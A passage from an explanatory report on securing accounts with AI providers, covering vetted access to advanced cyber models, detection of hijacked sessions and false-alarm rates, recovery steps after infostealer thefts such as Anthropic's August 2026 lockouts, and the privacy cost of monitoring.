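| Company attestation | The company says its sign-in resists phishing | Whether that is true of every employee, and still true |
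| Sign-in method reported at each login | How the employee signed in this time, according to the company's system | Whether the company set the system up correctly |
| Outside audit | What an auditor found on the day | What has changed since |

OpenAI's announcement of the rule mentions no audit and no penalty for a false statement. A company could also make a false statement in good faith if, for example, it gave passkeys to all its staff but left text-message codes on for people who lose a phone, or exempted the contractors who joined last month.

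OpenAI could check more remotely. Single sign-on standards such as OpenID Connect let the company's system report how each person signed in, so a provider could reject anyone who had used a password and a code. The report still comes from the company, but its sign-in system generates a new one at every login, which makes an accidental exception much easier to notice. A provider could also test accounts at random. If one employee in 20 could still sign in with a text-message code, testing 60 accounts at a large company would find at least one such account about 95% of the time.

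Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) does not list the security requirements for the partners that joined in June or explain how the company checks them. Some secrecy is reasonable, because attackers could learn what to expect from a published list. But without these details, outsiders can't judge whether the new partners are safer than the supplier whose access failed in April.

### The cost to small defenders

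A large bank has managed laptops, single sign-on and a team to fill in security questionnaires, while two volunteers who maintain widely used software may have none of these. Lindner expects AI-driven attacks to hurt smaller companies most, because they may struggle to keep up. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools.

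Tech Brew (2026) pointed out that a Discord group had access to Mythos before CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, which was an awkward result of the April launch. Nobody appears to have reported that CISA failed a security test. Its lack of access is an argument against limiting the model to so few organizations, but not against setting strict conditions for those that get it.

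The most useful control in the April case would have cost small defenders almost nothing. The laboratory sets permissions for each model, adds expiry dates and reads the logs, and a volunteer would barely notice any of this. Managed devices and company sign-on systems are much more expensive for a small team. A provider could waive both requirements for individuals who use a hardware key and accept a narrower permission.

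A provider can also offer a tool that does one job instead of open access to the model. Claude Security, for example, scans a customer's code and suggests patches. Someone who stole an account limited to that product could see the flaws in the owner's code, which is serious, but would have a harder time using the model to attack someone else's network. A limited tool suits a maintainer who wants to fix one project, but it is less useful to a researcher who needs to build a working exploit to prove that a flaw is real.

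Strict conditions also delay people who qualify. Contractors test models for dangerous abilities before release, and a two-week wait for an account may make their results too late to be useful. Software can avoid much of that delay by granting permission for a project's models when a manager assigns a tester to it, then removing that permission on the project's end date. People would then review only requests for restricted models. A short wait may matter less for defenders looking for flaws, since Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking, disclosing and patching the flaws its partners find.

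If access grows to the scale Anthropic expects, no set of entry conditions will prevent every leak. If each person had a one in 10,000 chance per year of losing or lending their access, 200,000 users would produce about 20 such cases a year. A laboratory planning for that many users would do better to limit what each account can reach than to rely on every partner's staff to be careful.

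## Detecting a takeover and recovering the account

Thieves will get into some accounts whatever precautions the owners take. The harm then depends on how soon someone notices and whether the owner shuts the thief out completely. Takeovers are hard to detect because a thief with a valid session looks much like the owner, and because hijacked accounts are so rare that most alarms are false.

### Signs that someone else is using the account

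OpenAI's *Why am I receiving a ‘Suspicious Activity Alert?’* lists the behaviour that triggers these alerts: logins from unexpected places or devices, sudden spikes in activity, changed settings, and more simultaneous sessions than usual. Owners can check for some of these themselves. Anthropic's *Managing your active sessions* describes a list of each session's browser, operating system, approximate location and last use, and ChatGPT has a similar one. A Windows session is strong evidence of a takeover if the owner has only used a Mac. Location is weaker evidence because Anthropic estimates it from the internet address. A VPN, which routes traffic through another computer, can make an owner in Leeds appear to be in Frankfurt.

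When an attacker signs in with a stolen password, a new session appears in the account's list of active sessions. An attacker who copies the owner's session token continues an existing session instead, so the list may not show anything new. The provider is better placed to catch this because it can see the same token used from two cities within minutes. It is normal for an owner to have two sessions in two places, such as a laptop at home and a phone on the train, but one session in two places usually means that the owner switched on a VPN or that someone copied the token.

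Usage while the owner is idle is suspicious, but less so than it used to be. According to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026), people use an open-source tool called OpenClaw to run AI agents that sometimes work around the clock. Heavy usage while the owner is asleep may therefore be legitimate. New API keys and coding-tool tokens are better evidence of a takeover, since most people create few of them and can tell at once whether a new one is theirs.

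The subject of the requests may also change. Sexual role-play is an obvious sign on a company's account. On a vetted security researcher's account, a better clue would be sudden requests about the network of a hospital the researcher has never worked for.

| Signal | Innocent explanation | How a thief can hide it |
|---|---|---|
| New device or network | New laptop, travel or a VPN | Use a proxy near the victim and copy the victim's browser settings |
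| One session in two places | A VPN switched on halfway through | Use a proxy in the victim's city |
| Usage while the owner is idle | An agent or scheduled job | Work during the owner's usual hours |
| New key or token | A new project or computer | Use the keys that already exist |
| Change of subject | A new job or hobby | Keep to ordinary requests |

Resellers of stolen access hide heavy use by spreading it over many accounts. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes "transfer stations", services that pool stolen credentials and rotate their customers' requests among them. If a reseller spread 50,000 requests a day over 500 accounts, each account would get only 100, which many owners would not notice. Unit 42 also found that attackers with a privileged developer account can remove billing limits and turn off usage alerts and logging. An organisation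 can use this to help detect a takeover by sending a warning to someone outside the account whenever anybody turns off its logs.

None of these signals is conclusive, so providers need to read sign-in signals and misuse signals together. A team that sees only logins may assume a new device means the owner is on holiday, while a team that sees only prompts may ban the owner for what the thief typed. If both teams could see that the forbidden requests began an hour after the new device appeared, they would probably suspect that the account had been stolen.

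In April 2026, Anthropic's flat-rate Claude subscriptions stopped covering outside agent tools, Axios reported, and people now pay extra to use them. A hijacked subscription that feeds a reseller may look like one whose owner is ignoring the new rule, since both produce heavy traffic from an outside program. The login history could help tell them apart.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 default accounts and thieves have hijacked 1,000 of them. Its detector catches 90% of the hijacked accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The provider also has 5,000 elevated accounts, which thieves hijack at the same rate. These numbers are invented.

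| | Default accounts | Elevated accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 1,000,000 | 5,000 |
| Hijacked | 1,000 | 5 |
| True alarms | 900 | 4.5 |
| False alarms | 9,990 | About 50 |
| All alarms | 10,890 | About 54 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 8% | 8% |

Innocent accounts outnumber hijacked ones 999 to one, so 92% of the detector's alarms are false even though it sounds accurate. It is no more reliable for elevated accounts, but they produce only 54 alarms, few enough for people to check. At 20 minutes each, that would take 18 hours, compared with 3,630 hours for the default accounts.

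A provider that locked every flagged default account would shut out 11 innocent owners for each thief it stopped. It would do better to ask for a fresh sign-in, which takes an owner with a passkey a few seconds and stops a thief who has only the session token. For elevated accounts, the provider can suspend the extra permissions and have someone contact the owner. It could even use a more sensitive detector there. A detector that caught 99% of hijacked accounts and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest would produce about 255 alarms, or 85 hours of work.

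Strong sign-in makes each takeover alarm less likely to be correct. If hardware keys cut takeovers of elevated accounts by 90%, there would still be about 50 false alarms but an average of only 0.5 hijacked accounts. Fewer than 1% of alarms would be correct, and reviewers who had seen a hundred false alarms in a row might stop looking carefully.

Combining signals helps a good deal. Suppose the provider adds a second detector that looks for misuse, catches 80% of hijacked accounts and also wrongly flags 1% of the others. For the million default accounts, the results depend on how the provider combines the two:

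| Rule for raising an alarm | Hijacked accounts flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-in detector only | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Either detector | 980 | 19,880 | 5% |
| Both detectors | 720 | 100 | 88% |
| Both, when a fifth of innocent owners flagged for sign-in also trip the misuse detector | 720 | 1,998 | 26% |

The first three rows assume that the detectors make independent errors. The last row is probably more realistic, because some innocent people look odd in several ways. A security consultant who travels, uses a VPN and tests a different client's network every month could set off both detectors. Requiring both alarms also misses 280 hijacked accounts, compared with 100 for the sign-in detector alone. It therefore makes sense to ask for a fresh sign-in after either alarm and to suspend the account only after both.

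The numbers also cover only one round of checks. If the sign-in detector checked accounts every week and its errors were random, an innocent owner would have about a 41% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. In practice, the detector would probably wrongly flag the same people repeatedly.

### Anthropic's lockouts in August 2026

In late August 2026, Anthropic told Claude users by email that thieves had copied their login sessions and used up their allowances. Zorz reported that the emails listed the malware found so far: Vidar, Lumma, StealC, RedLine and Acreed on Windows, and Atomic Stealer on a small number of Macs. Phones and tablets did not appear to be involved. Anthropic said it had no reason to connect the malware with Claude itself.

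The company signed the affected users out, removed their saved payment cards and refunded the charges it judged unauthorised. Malwarebytes' *Infostealers are hijacking Claude accounts at users' expense* (2026) explains how a thief could run up charges on a saved card. Subscribers can buy credits to keep using Claude after they reach their plan's limit, and an optional setting buys more whenever the balance runs low. With that setting on, a thief who used up the allowance and the credits could trigger further purchases. Removing the card prevents new charges to it even if the thief still has access.

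Anthropic advised users to scan for malware first, then secure the email account they used for Claude, change passwords saved in the browser and, finally, add their payment card again. Engadget's *Anthropic automatically signs out Claude users to protect them from hackers* notes that this order keeps the infostealer from taking the new session too.

At worst, the lockout would have inconvenienced someone whom Anthropic flagged by mistake, who would have needed a new login and a few minutes with a bank card. That makes it a sensible response when many alarms may be false. It is unknown how well the detection worked. Paubox, an email security company, points out that Anthropic has not disclosed how many accounts the thieves entered or what they did there.

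### What two owners could see

*Hackers Are Stealing Claude Sessions* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes Grant De Swardt, a Claude user whose recorded usage rose from 45% to 55% while he was idle. He also found Claude Code tokens that he had not authorised, and received a refund of £44.49.

New tokens are more convincing evidence of a takeover than extra usage, since a forgotten agent could explain the usage but would not normally authorise new tokens. They also complicate recovery, because the owner has to remove each one separately. A usage percentage can't show which session made the requests or what they were about. A record of the time of each request and the session or token that made it would help an owner prove a theft and check that it had ended.

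A second owner noticed the takeover only when a shop declined his card. *Session Hijacked, Bank Account Drained* (cyborghound), by a pseudonymous Claude user, describes how someone used his account to buy $341.12 of gift subscriptions on 17 April 2026, in three purchases within two minutes. Other accounts redeemed all three. His laptop's logs showed that its lid was closed at the time. His Google security log showed a session on Windows, and he says he has never owned a Windows computer.

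The closed lid rules out only that laptop, so the Windows session is stronger evidence. It may also point to a different route from the ones he suspects. He thinks someone copied a Claude login from a server or from his browser, but says he can't confirm either. If he used Google to log in to Claude and the thief was already in his Google account, the thief could have opened a new Claude session without stealing any Claude credential. Owners and providers can often establish that someone else used an account long before they know how that person got in, and sometimes they never find out.

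### The order of response

The safest order for recovering an account has six steps, and skipping any of them leaves a different problem behind:

| Step | What to do | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Contain the account | Use a clean device to sign out everywhere, delete leaked keys and remove the card | The thief keeps reading and spending during the clean-up |
| Clean the computer | Remove the malware or reinstall the system | The malware steals the next session |
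| Revoke sessions, tokens and keys | End each kind separately, including any the thief created | A coding tool or API key keeps working after the session ends |
| Secure the email account | Change its password, add a second factor and sign out other devices | The thief asks for a new login link |
| Review what the thief did | Check purchases, settings, connected tools and conversations | Exposed secrets and altered settings remain |
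| Restore access | Return the card, and any elevated permissions, last | The owner stays locked out of a safe account |

Published advice differs on where to begin. Anthropic could tell users to clean the computer first because the company had already contained their accounts. OpenAI's *How can I report fraud or suspicious activity?* starts with changing the password, then logging out of all devices and replacing API keys. OpenAI's separate advice on unrecognised activity also starts with the password and does not mention malware. Changing the password first works well if it was guessed or leaked, but malware on an infected computer may copy both the new password and the new session.

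Using a second device solves most of this problem. Gridinsoft, which sells anti-malware software, tells anyone who has received Anthropic's warning to log out all sessions from a clean device, then isolate and scan every computer used with Claude. Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, likewise recommends changing passwords from a secure device in *Anthropic Warns Infostealer Malware Is Stealing Claude Sessions, Risking Unauthorized Account Access* (2026). A phone will usually do, but the owner has to open Claude in its web browser because the mobile apps don't have the option to log out everywhere.

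Photographing the session list before ending any sessions is worth the minute it takes, because OpenAI does not show recently signed-out sessions. Longer investigations can wait until the account is locked. cyborghound opened his laptop at 20:33 and collected evidence before he started locking the account at 23:16. The thief had apparently already emptied the card, so the delay may have cost cyborghound nothing. At $32 a minute, Sysdig's worst-case estimate for a stolen cloud key, the same delay would have cost about $5,200.

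A malware scan that finds nothing is only weak evidence that the computer is clean. Notebookcheck, a technology news site, reports that Windows Defender did not react to the pirated game one victim had downloaded. The malware may also have copied the data and removed itself before the scan. If the account's usage allowance drains again after a new login, Gridinsoft recommends that the owner stop signing in on that computer and consider reinstalling the operating system.

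Revocation works best if the owner starts with the access that can be used to create new credentials. Someone with access to the mailbox can start a new session, and someone with a session can create a new API key, but an ordinary API key usually can't be used to get into the mailbox or start a session. If the owner deletes the keys while the thief still has a session, the thief may create new ones.

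Logging out of all ChatGPT sessions can take up to 30 minutes, during which a thief could create another key. The owner should immediately delete any key known to have leaked, then check the list of keys again after the 30 minutes. If the thief may also have had access to the owner's mailbox, the owner should secure it and then log out of all sessions again.

Some security measures that seem sufficient leave the thief logged in. OpenAI warns that turning on multi-factor authentication does not cancel existing logins. Ending a Google session may not end the sessions that other services opened through it. A user of the coding tool Cursor reports in a support forum post, *Google Account session persists even after revoking all active sessions*, that Cursor kept working after they ended every Google session.

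Owners can also have trouble finding everything they need to revoke. In a July 2026 request to OpenAI, *Add OAuth session management for OpenAI developer tools and Codex CLI*, a user complained that owners could not list or cancel Codex authorisations, and so could not tell whether an old server still had access. This is one customer's complaint, but OpenAI's list of active sessions still excludes Codex's command-line tool. Employees whose accounts are linked to their company's single sign-on can't use the list and have to ask an administrator.

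The review should cover what the thief could have taken out of the account as well as what is still in it. In cyborghound's case, signing the thief out would not have affected the three gift subscriptions, which other people were already using. Conversations may contain passwords or unpublished code, which a thief who has read them can still use after losing access to the account. Companies can make the review easier in advance by giving each product its own API key, since OpenAI lets customers track usage by key.

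### When the owner gets the blame

OpenAI says that its alerts "do not necessarily indicate wrongdoing", but an alert may still restrict what the account can do. It suggests that people who remain restricted turn off their VPN and use one trusted device and network. Most people can do this easily, but a dissident who needs a VPN to reach the service safely may have to choose between keeping that protection and regaining full use of the account.

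Owners of hijacked accounts may also have to prove the theft. cyborghound's bank asked for a police report, and eleven days after he contacted Anthropic, he was still waiting for an outcome from both the bank and the company. He argues that EU payment law entitled him to a refund by the end of the next business day, unless there were reasonable grounds to suspect him of fraud. Companies with a large API bill may be worse off, since Unit 42 says they have very little recourse to recover the money. The users Anthropic contacted in August did not have to prove the theft, because the company had found it itself.

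A provider can't assume that everyone who blames a hacker for misuse of their account is telling the truth. Someone who used a model to write malware has a strong reason to blame a hacker, and could prepare the excuse by sending the requests from another browser through a VPN. An owner who sold access to the account could also blame a hacker. The logs might look identical to those of a real takeover.

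The harm from wrongly believing a claim of compromise depends on the type of account. A dishonest person who gets a default account back gains little, because they could have opened another one. The provider can therefore readily restore a default account after a first incident, once the owner has secured it, and investigate a second incident more closely. Returning a Red account to someone who was misusing it could do real damage, so the provider has good reason to withhold the elevated permissions until it has interviewed the owner and, where there is one, the employer. Meanwhile, it can still let the owner use the standard model and download their own files, unless it doubts that the person asking is the owner.

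Finding the person behind a harmful request is harder still. Many customers of transfer stations are developers looking for cheap access, according to Unit 42, and one stolen account may carry requests from hundreds of them. The person who stole the session, the one who runs the transfer station and the one who typed the request may never have met. If police assume that the account's owner wrote everything in its history, they may attribute several strangers' requests to an innocent person.

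### The privacy cost of monitoring

Checking for a takeover means collecting more information about the account's owner. TypingDNA, which sells software that recognises people by how they type, summarises the signals in NIST's guidance on monitoring sessions: typing rhythm, browser and device details, location and the reputation of the internet address. If a session looks suspicious, the service can ask the user to sign in again, end the session or notify support staff. Typing rhythm could help detect a thief who chats through a website, but it is useless for API requests because nobody types them.

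NIST treats this kind of monitoring as optional, but its *Privacy Considerations* requires a service that does it to assess the privacy risks of the records it keeps. The document also prohibits the service from making consent to other uses of the data a condition of signing in. These rules apply to government systems, but an AI company could reasonably follow them, since a customer who accepts a location check to keep thieves out has not agreed to let the company use their location for advertising.

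The records can also help a thief, because anyone who takes over the account may be able to read the session list and see roughly where the owner has been signing in. Revealing even the city could endanger a journalist in hiding.

Looking for a change of subject is the most intrusive check, because software has to process what people write, and it may be most sensitive on the accounts where privacy matters most. A provider can limit the intrusion by first checking information about the login and the amount of use, examining the text only if those look wrong, and having software sort the text into broad topics before any person reads it. This would miss a careful thief who used a nearby proxy and kept to the owner's usual volume, which is probably acceptable for an ordinary account. Vetted users could do more harm to others, so a provider can fairly ask them to accept closer monitoring if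 it explains the terms before they enrol.

### What to tell victims and other providers

In its emails, Anthropic told victims what had happened, which malware to look for and what to do in which order. Victims would also benefit from knowing when the thief first got in, whether anyone opened or exported old conversations, and which tokens or keys were created during that time. A victim whose conversations were exported may need to warn clients or change passwords at work, but there is less to worry about if the thief only ran new prompts. If the provider can't tell what the thief did, it should say so, because victims could easily take silence to mean that their conversations were safe.

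Zorz warns that criminals may send emails that imitate Anthropic's. A provider can reduce this danger by asking users to open the site themselves instead of following a link, and by repeating the notice inside the account after the owner signs back in. Posting it there before signing everyone out would also alert the thief.

One infected computer often holds sessions for several companies, so when Anthropic detects a theft, the victim's Google or OpenAI account may also be compromised without those companies knowing. At present, it is mostly up to the victim to tell them. Providers could warn one another directly, but this would reveal which services a person uses, perhaps without their knowledge. Sharing details of the attackers' computers raises fewer privacy problems. Unit 42 has published 16 internet addresses linked to stolen access, 12 used for model requests and four for logins, and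 shared its findings with the other members of the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security companies. Such lists go out of date as criminals change addresses, and an old address may be reassigned to an innocent customer. A provider should therefore respond to a match by asking the user to sign in again, and look for other evidence before suspending anyone.
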